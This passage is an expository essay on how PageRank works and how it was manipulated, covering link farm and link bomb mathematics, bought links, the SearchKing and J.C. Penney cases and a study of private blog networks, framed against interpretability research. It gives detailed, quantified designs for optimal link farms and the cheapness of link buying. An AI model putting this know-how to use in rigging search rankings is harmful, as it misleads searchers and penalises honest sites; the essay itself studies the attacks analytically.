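# PageRank manipulation and the limits of interpretability: does understanding an algorithm make it resist misuse?

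## What PageRank computes and what it means to understand an algorithm

PageRank is a method for scoring web pages by the links between them. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page developed it at Stanford University in the second half of the 1990s, and it became the best-known part of Google, the search engine they built there. Their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, gives the formula and the value they usually used for its one adjustable number. Google still lists PageRank among its core ranking systems, but notes that the way it works has changed a lot since the company's launch.

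PageRank's public rule fits on one line, and anyone with some algebra can check it. Mathematicians have proved that it gives exactly one set of scores for any collection of linked pages. People still manipulated it for profit. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out which arrangements of links raise a page's score the most. They considered whether publishing the answer would help spammers and thought it would not, because in their experience spammers were already using all of these techniques widely.

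Only the link score was public. Google combined it with other signals, such as how well a page's text matched the query. *Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) points out that Google disclosed neither how it computed those signals nor how it combined them. A spammer who reached the top of Google's results had therefore beaten a partly secret system. The puzzle concerns only the link score, which was fully public.

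### Links as votes

The idea behind PageRank comes from academic citation, where a paper that many others cite is probably worth reading. PageRank counts a link as a vote for the page it points to. A vote weighs more when it comes from a page with a high score, and a page with many links splits its vote equally among them. A single link from the home page of Yahoo, then the leading web directory, could thus outweigh dozens of links from obscure pages.

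This makes the definition circular, since every score depends on other scores. Brin and Page made sense of it by imagining a reader who wanders the web forever. In *PageRank beyond the Web*, Gleich (2014) describes this reader as tossing a weighted coin on every page. If the coin lands heads, the reader clicks one of the page's links at random. If it lands tails, the reader makes a random jump, moving to some other page without following a link. The chance of heads is called the damping factor, written c and usually set at 0.85, so on average the reader follows between five and six links before jumping. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run.

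Without the random jump, a reader who reached two pages that link only to each other would never leave, and those two pages would accumulate score from every page that led to them. The jump also gives some score to every page the reader can jump to, even one with no incoming links.

In the notation of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, the scores are the solution of an equation that holds for each page:

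p = cTᵀp + (1−c)/N

Here p is the list of all the scores, N is the number of pages, and T is a table of links whose entry for pages i and j is one divided by the number of links on page i if page i links to page j, and zero otherwise. The raised T means that rows and columns change places, so each page's row contains the entries for links into that page. The term cTᵀp gives the score each page receives through links, multiplied by the damping factor c, and (1−c)/N is each page's equal share of the random jumps.

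The 1998 formula leaves out the division by N, although Brin and Page wrote that the scores add up to one. Leaving out N multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. In one sentence, Brin and Page also described the damping factor as the chance that the reader gets bored, but in their formula that chance is one minus the damping factor.

### A web of three pages

In a web of three pages, A links to B, B links to A, and C links to A. If c is 0.85, each page gets 0.15 / 3 = 0.05 from random jumps. No page links to C, so its score is 0.05. A links only to B, so B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A. B and C both link only to A, so A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + 0.05). Solving the two equations gives A a score of about 0.486 and B about 0.464, and the three scores add up to one.

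Nobody can solve the equation by hand for the whole web, so a search engine starts with a guess and applies the rule repeatedly. Starting the three pages with equal scores gives the following.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.333 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.574 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.581 | 0.369 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.050 |
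| 40 | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.050 |

The scores of A and B swing back and forth because the same score repeatedly passes between them. B has the higher score in every even round up to the fourteenth. But each swing is 85% the size of the one before, so the scores settle.

The same shrinking explains why there is only one answer. If two different lists of scores both satisfied the equation, subtracting one from the other would cancel the random-jump term. The remaining list of differences would have to stay the same after one pass along the links and a multiplication by 0.85. A pass along the links cannot increase the total size of the differences, because each page only divides what it has among its links. So the total would be at most 85% of itself, which is possible only if it is zero. *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank* describes this in terms of two wandering readers.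 If they start with different odds of being on each page, every step brings their odds closer together.

Gleich gives a bound on the total error across all the scores: after k rounds, it is at most 2 × cᵏ. For c = 0.85, that is under a thousandth after 50 rounds, regardless of the web's size. This speed made the method practical, and Brin and Page could score 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

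### Links in place of quality

Search engine users want good pages, but no formula measures quality directly. Links are a proxy, something measurable that stands in for quality. Brin and Page reasonably argued that Yahoo's home page would probably not link to a page that was poor or had a broken address. This argument holds as long as people link to pages because they find them useful.

Gaming a system means changing its inputs to get a better result without improving what the system is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), a paper on how people respond to automated decisions, separates gaming from improvement by whether a person's response to a scoring rule causes a change in the underlying quality or only in the score. The owner of a cookery site who tests the recipes properly, and gains links because they now work, has improved the site. An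 owner who instead sets up other sites to link to it, without improving the recipes, has gamed the ranking. The formula cannot distinguish between these cases because links are its only input.

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the general problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and calls it overly simple. Many measures do remain useful after becoming targets, at least for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more carefully that a correlation between a proxy and a goal in existing cases does not establish that whatever scores highest on the proxy will also do best on the goal. Designers therefore have to test a proxy under the pressure it will face in use. For PageRank, that pressure came from the ranking itself. Brin and Page knew that companies were already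 manipulating search engines for profit, but their evidence came from a web where most links had been made before a link score had any commercial value.

Misuse is any use of a system against its purpose, and gaming is one kind of misuse. For example, a person who gets a chatbot to help with a fraud misuses it without gaming any score.

### Three things one can know about an algorithm

"Understanding" PageRank can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

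One kind of understanding is knowing what the rule computes, and for PageRank this knowledge is about as complete as it gets for any algorithm. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) lists six simple properties and proves that PageRank is the only way of scoring the pages of a network that has all six. One property is that a page which repeats its entire set of links any number of times changes nobody's score. This helps protect web rankings from manipulation, since adding links is easy. Researchers have also used PageRank to look for the best tennis player in history, treating each match as a link from the loser to the winner. There the property is a defect, because, as the paper notes, the top player would still come first if their defeats were multiplied by a thousand. The proof is equally valid in both settings, but whether the property is desirable depends on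 what the scores are for.

A second thing to know is why the rule gives a particular output for particular inputs, which requires the data as well as the formula. Stoyanovich and Goodman, a computer scientist and a law professor, illustrate this with a ranking of 51 university computer science departments. Suppose that the published formula gives a weight of 0.5 to students' test scores, 0.3 to research output and 0.2 to the number of faculty. Size has the smallest weight but decides which departments rank highest, because it varies enormously between departments and correlates with research output, while test scores are nearly the same everywhere. In the three-page web, likewise, A's score of 0.486 consists of 0.050 from random jumps, about 0.394 from B and about 0.043 from C. The map of links is needed to see that A leads B only because of C's link.

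The third is knowing how the rule behaves when people choose the inputs to exploit it. Suppose the owner of B puts up two blank pages, each with a single link to B. There are now five pages, and each one's share of the random jumps falls to 0.03. Solving the equation again gives B about 0.462 and A about 0.448. B now ranks above A, even though the new pages offer readers nothing and the formula has worked exactly as its designers described.

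Two of the six properties in Was and Skibski's proof do concern manipulation. One is the property about repeated links, and the other is about copies. If two pages have identical outgoing links, merging them gives a page with their combined score and leaves every other page's score unchanged. Merging also combines their minimum scores, so the property rules out gaining by splitting a page into copies only if the copies must share the original page's minimum. On the web as the equation describes it, every new page has its own minimum, so the property doesn't prevent this kind of gain. Was and Skibski also say that PageRank "is not resilient to other types of manipulations".

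Bianchini and colleagues proved that the total score of any group of pages has a ceiling, set by the number of pages in the group plus whatever score flows in from outside. They took this as a sign of robustness, since a small group with few links from elsewhere cannot contain a high-scoring page. From the same equations they also derived advice for raising a group's score, such as splitting the content of one large page across many small ones. Both conclusions are correct, because the ceiling limits a small group but the group's owner can raise it by adding pages.

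How far a site owner will go to raise a page's rank depends on what a page costs to set up and what a high rank is worth, and neither figure appears in the equation. Someone who knows the rule and can explain its outputs therefore does not automatically know how it will behave under attack, even though mathematicians could derive the attacks once they asked about them. The histories of PageRank, secret ranking rules, public encryption algorithms and very simple statistical models test whether people who understand a rule in those two ways also know how it will stand up to those who want to exploit it.

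### Interpretability

A similar question arises in research on artificial intelligence, where researchers start with much less understanding of the system because nobody writes down the rule that a modern AI model follows. Engineers build a neural network, a program containing a huge number of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. The engineers can look up every number and still have no idea why the model gave a certain answer. Interpretability research tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by what it computes internally. (Stoyanovich and Goodman use "interpretability" more broadly, for any ranking whose results make sense to the people concerned.) White-box methods inspect a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The hope, which researchers dispute,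 is that people who could see what a model computes could make sure that it deserves their trust. People have been able to see what PageRank computes since 1998.

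## Link farms and the mathematics of the best attack

The designers of PageRank expected people to attack it. In 1998, Brin and Page wrote *The PageRank Citation Ranking* with two Stanford colleagues, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd. They warned that because a simple program can create huge numbers of web pages, any evaluation method that counts features people can replicate is open to manipulation.

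The four were most confident about a personalised version of the method, in which the reader's random jump leads only to one or a few pages that suit a particular user, such as that user's own home page, rather than to any page with equal probability. They called such rankings "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". A new page starts with a score of zero because the reader never jumps to it, and a thousand new pages that link to each other still have no score to pass on. A page can rise only with links from pages the reader already reaches. The four conceded that companies might buy links on important sites, but this seemed under control because it costs money.

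That claim of immunity covers only the personalised versions. In most of the paper's experiments the reader jumped to every page with equal probability, as in the standard equation, so every page had a minimum score to pass on through its links. The four also considered a compromise in which the reader jumps only to the top-level pages of web servers, but they noted that anyone could manipulate this version fairly easily by setting up many servers that all link to one site. A group of pages set up to raise a target page's score by linking to it is called a link farm.

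### The best farm for a single page

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out how a spammer with a fixed number of pages should link them. In their model, a farm has one target page, which the spammer wants searchers to see, and k boosting pages, which exist only to pass score to the target. Domain fees, hosting, hardware and the spammer's time limit k. The farm may also receive links from pages the spammer does not control, such as a web directory or an unmoderated bulletin board. The score these links carry, λ, is held fixed in the model because the spammer can neither change the scores of those pages much nor decide where their other links go.

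They proved that the target's score is highest when every boosting page links only to the target, the target links back to one or more boosting pages and nothing else, and all outside links point at the target.

Most of this follows from how PageRank passes score through links. A second link on a boosting page would halve the score that page sends directly to the target. Score from an outside link to a boosting page reaches the target one step later than it would from a direct link, and loses 15% on the way.

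A spammer also gains by linking the target page back to its boosting pages, though this is less obvious because no searcher needs to see those pages. A page does not lower its own score by linking to another page, and the score the target sends to its boosting pages returns two steps later, after two multiplications by 0.85. About 72% comes back on each round trip, and the series adds up to about 3.6 times the original amount. A spammer who leaves out the link back therefore gives up most of the available score.

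In their notation, the target's score p₀ in the best farm is:

p₀ = [cλ + (1−c)(ck+1)/N] / (1−c²)

Together, the boosting pages receive k(1−c)/N from random jumps and cp₀ from the target. They pass c times this total to the target. The target also receives cλ from outside and (1−c)/N from random jumps, so p₀ = cλ + c[k(1−c)/N + cp₀] + (1−c)/N. Solving for p₀ gives the formula.

With c = 0.85, 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the target scores about 460/N. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 3,000. Each further boosting page adds the same amount, about 0.46/N.

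The upper limit that Bianchini and colleagues proved for any group of pages still holds. On a web whose scores add up to one, the farm's 1,001 pages have a total score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages. The spammer has only moved score around within the group. A search engine cannot remove the problem by adjusting the damping factor. At c = 0.5, the target would still score 334/N, against 0.5/N for a page without incoming links. Links between legitimate pages would also count for less.

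### Farms that join forces

Even the best single farm wastes some PageRank. The target links back to the 1,000 boosting pages, so each of them has a PageRank of 0.541/N, well above the minimum of 0.15/N, and together they have more than the target does. A lone target has no better page to link to, because the model does not let a page link to itself.

Joining two link farms can raise the PageRank of both target pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared three ways of doing this. If every boosting page links to both targets, each target ends up with the average of the two original scores, which helps the owner of the smaller farm at the expense of the other. Linking the targets to each other while keeping their links to the boosting pages has the same effect, with only two new links. Both owners gain if the targets link to each other and to nothing else. Two farms of 1,000 boosting pages then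 give their targets a PageRank of 851/N each, up from 460/N.

The targets' gain comes entirely from the boosting pages, because the two farms' combined PageRank is 2,002/N both before and after the merger. Once the targets stop linking to them, the boosting pages fall to the minimum of 0.15/N. Each set of 1,000 loses 391/N, which is exactly what each target gains. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina attribute the improvement to better "housekeeping".

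When farms of different sizes join, the smaller one gains more. If one has 100 boosting pages and the other 1,000, the formula for joined farms shows that the PageRank of the smaller farm's target rises from about 46/N to about 437/N, while that of the larger farm's target rises only from 460/N to about 500/N. The owner of the large farm could therefore charge for joining, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected some alliances to be deals between a client and a service provider.

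In bigger alliances, the members' interests can conflict. Suppose ten farms have 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. If their targets form a ring, in which each links to the next, the PageRank of the largest farm's target drops from about 4,600/N to about 4,320/N, and its owner would do better to leave or charge the others for staying. If every target links to every other target, all ten gain. The smallest goes from 460/N to about 4,150/N and the largest from 4,600/N to about 5,200/N.

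Members also have reason to turn away newcomers that are too small. A ring of two farms with 20 and 10 boosting pages should admit a third only if it has at least 16. For an alliance of four farms with 100 boosting pages each, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina tried all 1,606 ways of linking the four targets so that each can reach every other. A target's PageRank ranged from about 32/N to 165/N, depending on the arrangement, so the members could divide their combined PageRank in almost any proportion.

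### Attacks that need no coordination

A link bomb is an attempt by a group, such as supporters of a cause, to raise the ranking of a page it cannot edit. In *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2018, first presented in preliminary form in 2005), Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail studied what such a group should do when it can change the links on its own pages but not those on the target.

Adalı and colleagues proved that the best attack is for every attacker to link directly to the target and to nothing else. Attackers do worse if they also link to each other, even though a vote weighs more when it comes from a page with a high score. The table gives the target's score for 1,000 pages with c = 0.85 and no links from outside. The first four rows use Adalı and colleagues' formulas, which assume the target has no outgoing links, and the last two use Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's.

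| Arrangement of the 1,000 pages | Target's score, in units of 1/N |
|---|---|
| Each links to the target and to all the others | 1.0 |
| Each links to the target and to the next page in a circle | 111 |
| Each links to the target, and all but one also link to a central page | 118 |
| Each links only to the target | 128 |
| Each links only to the target, and the target links back | 460 |
| Two such farms, with targets that link only to each other | 851 for each target |

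In the first row, every page has 1,000 links, so the target gets only a thousandth of each vote. In the proof, score is treated as a flow that shrinks by the factor c with each link it follows. A direct link delivers 85% of an attacker's score to the target. Going through another page loses at least another 15%, and adding a second link sends part of the flow elsewhere. The attackers can raise their own scores by linking to each other, but the target loses more from those links than it gains.

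This holds for each attacker regardless of what the others do. A thousand strangers can therefore carry out the best possible attack without any contact, and it looks exactly as if a thousand people had independently liked the same page. Adalı and colleagues point out that nobody could then be held responsible for leading it. In a tree-shaped attack, by contrast, a few prominent pages near the top would reveal the organisers.

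Searchers see a page's position in the results, and a higher score does not guarantee a better position, because an attack might raise a rival page's score even more. Adalı and colleagues proved that linking directly to the target is also best for its position. When the attackers link only to the target, their score can reach a rival only through the target.

The two proofs arrive at different best attacks, one uncoordinated and the other a farm with links in both directions, because they differ in who controls the target's links. A farm's owner can edit the target. The boosting pages should still link only to the target, as Adalı and colleagues' attackers do, but the target should link to a page that sends the score straight back, which any boosting page does. This change raises the target's score from 128/N to 460/N. Adalı and colleagues derive the best farm from their own results in this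 way.

The best arrangement also depends on what the site's owner wants to maximise. In *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks*, De Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren (2007) studied an owner who wants the highest total score for all the site's pages. If the owner is willing to cut the site off from the rest of the web, removing every link to other sites works best. They therefore required every page to have some route out. The best site is then a chain in which each page links forward to the next one and back to all the earlier ones, and only the last page links to another site. PageRank's imagined reader has to walk the whole chain to get out by following links, and at almost every step may click a link that leads back towards the start.

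Dense links inside a group are thus an advantage when the goal is to raise the group's total score, though they ruin an attack on behalf of one page. In a paper in Davison's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López calculated that a group of pages can multiply its total score by at most about seven by linking internally. Only groups with few links from outside come close to that. By contrast, a farm can multiply one page's score by thousands because it concentrates the group's score there.

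A modest rise in score can move a page far up the ranking because many pages have almost the same low score. Baeza-Yates and colleagues tested this on a map of 310,486 Spanish websites. They took 242 sites from the directory of an agency that certifies quality and calculated what would happen if these sites linked to each other. On a scale where 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 is the top, the group's average position rose from 0.77 to 0.99 when every site linked to all the others, and to 0.985 when each site linked to only about ten others.

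### What spammers had already built

Link farms were on the web before these papers appeared. Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004), in *Ranking the Web Frontier*, calculated PageRank for 100 million pages from a crawl at IBM. With random jumps to all pages, 11 of the top 20 were pornographic. Each of the 11 seemed to have got there because its owner had created many pages that linked to it and passed on their minimum scores. Eiron and colleagues noted that a spammer can also pass the score up through several layers of pages, so that the pages in the middle need only a moderate number of incoming links. By the formulas above, each extra layer reduces the score that passes through it by 15%.

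Eiron and colleagues then repeated the calculation with jumps to only two trusted sites, and found no pornography in the top 1,000. The farms were still on the web, but their pages no longer had a minimum score to pass on. This is good evidence for the distinction the designers drew in 1998, but it does not show that the restricted version would have stayed free of spam in use. Spammers had no reason to attack an experimental ranking, and Eiron and colleagues acknowledged that the alternatives might not have come under direct attack yet.

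Eiron and colleagues also ranked whole web hosts instead of pages, which stops a spammer from gaining by adding pages to one host. They judged 14 of the top 100 hosts questionable. One pornography company had 1,442,013 host names under a single domain, and they could see no reason for this except to manipulate such rankings. Page, Brin and their colleagues had described nearly the same trick six years earlier.

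Real farms may also have gained more PageRank than the standard equation implies. A crawler learns of many pages it has not yet visited. It knows of no links on those pages, so the imagined reader can leave them only by a random jump. In the IBM calculations, the random jump had a weight of 0.82 for pages but only 0.17 for hosts, where a far smaller share of the graph was unvisited. Eiron and colleagues thought this explained much of the difference in how badly spam affected the two rankings.

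Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina believed their theorems would tell spammers nothing new. They saw their contribution as formalising the techniques, measuring their effect and comparing them. The IBM crawl supports their view, at least for simple farms. So do the Spanish data that Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected in 2004, which included groups of dozens of sites, each named after a different Spanish city, that belonged to the same tour operator or hotel company. Neither finding shows that spammers had discovered the best way to join two farms, which nearly doubles the targets' scores. For that, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina cited only their experience and gave no count. Search engines could use the theorems too, because a farm with a regular shape gives them a pattern to look for.

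A search practitioner had the opposite complaint, that the work was out of date. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005), whose writer admitted to having stopped reading at the introduction, objected that good link spammers no longer connected their pages to each other. It said they just got links from as many pages as possible, without seeking out pages with high PageRank.

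The theorems are consistent with much of this. In the best farm, no boosting page links to another, and the score comes from the number of pages. The method the practitioner described is close to the direct attack, which Adalı and colleagues proved is best for people who cannot edit the target.

The disagreement is over the links that leave the target. A spammer who drops them to avoid detection needs about 3,600 boosting pages, instead of 1,000, to reach 460/N. If a program generates the pages, the extra 2,600 may be worth adding to make the farm harder to recognise.

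Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina made a similar point in a part of the paper that the practitioner had not reached. They expected spammers to depart from the best structure to avoid detection, but not so far that they lost most of the benefit. They drew one tangled network of pages and showed that it was an alliance of seven farms. In one corner, a group of three pages raised its target's PageRank as much as 2.7 ordinary boosting pages would. They also thought that irregular farms were typical of the more sophisticated spammers, whose pages ranked higher.

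### What the formulas leave out

The mathematics is correct about the weak point. Every new page brings a minimum score, so anyone who can create pages cheaply can generate PageRank, and the equation gives the exact yield per page. The equation does not include costs or profits, so it cannot predict how many farms people will build or how large they will be. The model also omits the chance that a search engine will notice a farm and remove it. A spammer who considers that risk may well prefer a structure that is second best according to the theorems.

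The target's position also depends on its rivals' scores, so a formula for its own score is not enough to predict it. Adalı and colleagues simulated attacks by 10 pages on artificial webs of 1,000 pages. The attack usually took the target to the top where the links were spread at random and most pages had similar scores. It usually fell short of the top where a few pages were far more popular than the rest, as on the real web. Their theorem also assumes that a search engine calculates PageRank once for the whole web and uses the result for every query. If it recalculated the scores using only the pages that match a query, direct links would no longer be the best attack. In their example there is no best attack, because adding one more link to the target always helps.

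The link farm model's largest simplification is to treat λ, the score that comes in through outside links, as fixed. Adalı and colleagues called this a significant limitation. Du, Shi and Zhao's *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* relaxed the assumption by letting the spammer control some pages outside the farm. By the model's formula, a single link from a page with a score of 150/N and no other outgoing links raises the target's score as much as 1,000 boosting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe spammers picking up such links where they can, on bulletin boards and in directories. A spammer could also offer to pay the owner of a popular page for a link, and the only safeguard PageRank's designers mentioned against this was the cost.

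## Bought links and Google bombs

A site owner can buy links instead of building a farm. The seller often runs a genuine site that already has incoming links, and adds one more outgoing link to a page. This raises λ, the outside score that the theorems about farms hold fixed. The pattern of links may not reveal the sale, because a paid link looks the same as an unpaid one on a map of the web.

The equation also suggests why owners would be willing to sell links, since adding one hardly changes the seller's own score. Each new link slightly reduces the score that the seller's page passes to every page it already links to, including those of earlier buyers. A link from a page with a score of 150/N is worth 1,000 boosting pages if it is the page's only link, but 20 if the page has 50 links.

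### The toolbar score

Buyers still needed to know which pages had a high score. In 2000, Google released a toolbar for Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser with an optional meter that showed the PageRank of the current page as a number from 0 to 10. According to Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score*, most users probably never switched the meter on. The people who did worked in search engine optimisation, the business of getting pages to rank higher, and a market in links grew up to serve them.

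The score was a poor guide to what a link was worth. It didn't reflect how many links a page had, so a buyer who relied on it alone would pay the same for one of five links on a page as for one of two hundred. A high score also didn't guarantee a high search ranking, since Google weighed many other signals. But buyers and sellers could both look up the score for free, which made it a convenient basis for a price. *On the economy of web links*, from 2003, proposed a standard exchange rate between links and money. Open sales were still fairly rare then, but a black market was growing.

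Google tried to discourage people from collecting PageRank scores in bulk. Willison (2005), in *Dissecting the Google Firefox Toolbar*, found that each request for a score had to include a code calculated from the page's address, presumably for this reason. One of the toolbar's files contained the method for calculating the code, which used a text that began "Mining PageRank is AGAINST". Anyone who opened the file could copy the method, and outside tools kept fetching scores until Google stopped providing them.

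Google withdrew the public PageRank score gradually. It dropped the score from its tools for site owners in 2009, closed a web directory that displayed it in 2010 and ended the toolbar's support for Firefox in 2011. Chrome, Google's own browser, never had the toolbar. The last update to the score that Search Engine Land knew of came in 2013. In March 2016, as Schwartz reported in *Google has confirmed it is removing Toolbar PageRank*, the company said it would remove the public score but keep using PageRank internally. Few people were still looking at the score by then. It disappeared on 15 April, according to Schwartz's *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark* (2016), which adds that Google had been trying for years to play down PageRank's importance.

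Search Engine Land expected the link trade to continue without the score. Buyers and sellers had lost a convenient way to value links, but they knew Google still relied on links.

### SearchKing

The first court case over PageRank concerned SearchKing, a company in Oklahoma City. In 2002 it launched the PR Ad Network, which looked for sites with a high PageRank, asked their owners to sell advertising space, and placed clients' text advertisements and links there. The network openly charged according to each site's toolbar score, as Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* explains.

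Google responded by lowering SearchKing's score. Grimmelmann (2009), in *The Google Dilemma*, says it fell from 8 to 4. Washington Monthly gives the same figures and reports that the ad network's score fell from 2 to 0. In *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google*, SearchKing's chief executive, Bob Massa, recalled a drop from 7 to 4. Massa denied running a link farm and described the sites SearchKing hosted as small independent directories. Grimmelmann notes that some observers disagreed because SearchKing's clients linked to each other despite having nothing else in common.

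SearchKing sued for more than $75,000 and asked the court to order Google to restore its scores. Google restored SearchKing's PageRank in November 2002, but SearchKing continued the suit "as a matter of principle". In January 2003 the court refused the order. Samson, in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, points out that Google had conceded that it deliberately set the score below what its normal algorithms would have given. The judge held that this made no difference, because a PageRank was an opinion about a site's significance that nobody could prove false, and so was covered by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. According to passages quoted in *Another Google Lawsuit Over PageRank* (2006), the judge also found that SearchKing had knowingly built a business on a number it did not control. The court dismissed the case in May.

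SearchKing's lawyer objected that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could invent an opinion. A commentator in *No Injunction for SearchKing*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), saw no contradiction, since a person can reach an opinion by an objective procedure. The commentator added that the argument fitted SearchKing's case badly, because SearchKing was complaining that Google had not treated it objectively. Grimmelmann thought the result was right, since link farms would overrun a search engine that could not demote sites. The reasoning was more worrying, because it would equally protect a malicious demotion. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012), which Google commissioned, later cited the ruling in arguing that the Constitution fully protects search results.

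An outsider could not have predicted SearchKing's score of 4 from the published formula, because Google had overridden the formula in response to an attack on it. Google did not have to announce when it did this.

### J.C. Penney

For months up to February 2011, including the Christmas season, the American department store chain J.C. Penney ranked first in Google's results for a wide range of products. *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, a New York Times investigation (Segal, 2011), lists "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs", "skinny jeans", "home decor" and "furniture" among the searches. Penney ranked above the manufacturer for "Samsonite carry on luggage".

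The newspaper asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at the New York firm Blue Fountain Media, to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "casual dresses", "evening dresses" and "little black dress" linked directly to Penney's main page for dresses. Many were on sites about subjects unrelated to clothes, including cameras, dogs, snoring and diamond drills. Some of the sites seemed nearly abandoned. Penney said it had not authorised the links or known about them, and fired its search consultancy, SearchDex.

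When the Times presented this evidence to Google, Matt Cutts, who led the company's work against web spam, confirmed that the links broke its guidelines. Google began to demote Penney by hand on Wednesday, 9 February. At 7 pm Penney was still first for "Samsonite carry on luggage" and "living room furniture". By 9 pm it was 71st and 68th, respectively. Across 59 searches, its average position had already slipped from 1.3 on 1 February to 4 on 8 February, before the manual demotion, and was 52 on 10 February.

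Google had already caught violations connected with Penney's site three times, most recently in November 2010. Each time it took steps that lowered the site's results, but it did not go back to check whether the violations continued. The links that raised Penney's results over the Christmas season remained in place until a newspaper hired someone to look for them.

The Penney case is limited evidence about PageRank, because nobody outside Google could tell how much of Penney's rise came from the score the links carried and how much from their wording. Each link contained a phrase that shoppers type into Google, and Google used such phrases in deciding which searches a page should appear for.

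### Private blog networks

A newspaper investigation starts from a case where bought links worked, so it cannot show how often they do. Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Purchased Fame* by buying links from private blog networks, groups of websites that look like ordinary blogs but exist to sell links. An operator typically buys domain names that unrelated sites already link to, so the pages start with more than the minimum score. The operator then publishes a post of several hundred words around each paid link. Links between the network's own sites would raise its score further but also make it easier to detect.

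Van Goethem and colleagues set up 12 websites by registering expired domain names and restoring old versions of the pages. They left the sites untouched for at least four months to reduce the effect of the change of owner on the results, then bought one link service for each site, for $427 in total. They looked for each site daily in the top 50 Google and Bing results for relevant searches, from a month before the links arrived until three months after.

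| Price of an order | Orders | Links the seller reported | Price per link | Sites that rose to first place on Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4 | 26 to 74 | $0.08 to $0.23 | 1 |
| $24 to $30 | 4 | 5 | $4.80 to $6.00 | 2 |
| $59 to $86 | 4 | 7 to 281 (one seller gave no number) | $0.26 to $8.43 | 1 |

Most of the cheapest services created fake user profiles on other people's websites and put the link there. Nearly all the others used private blog networks.

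On Google, even the expensive links did not appear to improve rankings, and two of the sites that received them fell. Van Goethem and colleagues suspected that Google had recognised the sources of the links and penalised the sites. If so, someone could also buy links to harm a competitor. On Bing, four sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place, and the links to one of them cost only $6.

Van Goethem and colleagues acknowledge that twelve sites are too few to establish a general success rate. Google also sometimes blocked their automated searches, which left gaps in the daily record. Even so, the same links led to very different outcomes on the two search engines, so whether a bought link works depends heavily on what a search engine does besides counting it.

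The second part of the study measured the trade. Van Goethem and colleagues started with 50 sites in private blog networks, found the pages those sites linked to, and then searched for other sites that linked to the same pages. Two rounds of this produced 52,777 candidates. They trained a program on sites they had labelled by hand, and it marked 3,552 of the candidates as belonging to private blog networks. When they checked a tenth of the results, they found six errors among the sites it had marked and none among the rest. Because the search followed suspicious links, the count cannot be used to estimate what share of the whole web belongs to such networks.

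These sites had 12,848 identifiable customers, each with links from an average of about 14 sites. More than a third of the customers were businesses. About 6% had at some point served malicious or illicit content, such as phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In a separate 35-day monitoring period, customers that began serving such content did so an average of 138 days after getting their links.

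### Cost as a safeguard

In 1998, PageRank's designers expected cost to keep link buying under control. That can work only if the links needed for a high rank cost more than that rank is worth.

A high rank was often very valuable. Segal cites an estimate by the advertising company Chitika that the first result gets 34% of the traffic from a Google search. Americans searched for "dresses" 11.1 million times a month, so Penney may have gained about 3.8 million visits a month from that one word. Van Goethem and colleagues report that an advertisement above the search results can cost more than $50 per click. A buyer could get a mid-priced set of five links for $30.

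Penney's 2,015 links would have cost about $12,000 at $6 each, the price per link in those mid-priced orders. That is a third of a cent per visit in the first month alone. This is only an illustration, since it combines prices and traffic from different years, and 2,015 links from private blog networks might not have had the same effect. Penney played down the value of its rankings and said that only 7% of its site's traffic came from unpaid search results. Even if the estimate of visits were ten times too high, each visit would have cost about three cents.

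Sellers could charge so little because their costs were low. Van Goethem and colleagues estimated that one provider, SEO Ways, spent roughly $6,000 a month on servers, domain names and internet addresses. In one month it added links to 796 new customers, who would have paid at least $119,400 at its lowest price of $150 (the study gives roughly $110,000). For a second provider, Marketing1on1, they estimated revenue of $172,480 and costs of $30,880. The second estimate is less reliable because it multiplies the lowest package price by 3,520 links to new customers. Each package included at least ten links, so some customers may be counted more than once.

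The designers were thinking of important sites, and links on the most prominent ones may well have stayed expensive. But buyers could pay less for large numbers of links from lesser sites. All of those sites had some score to pass on in the standard ranking, though many would have had none in the personalised ranking that the designers were discussing.

Buyers risked losing more by getting caught than they paid for the links. Penney lost its search positions for dozens of products within days, far more than $12,000 worth of links could have bought back. Google's staff and the software they built around the formula created this deterrent. It was far from complete, since the private blog networks added links to 25,271 domains during the 35 days they were monitored.

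### Google bombs

Adalı and colleagues describe link bombs that raise a page's score. The Google bombs that became famous a few years after Google launched worked mainly by associating a phrase with a page, and they cost nothing.

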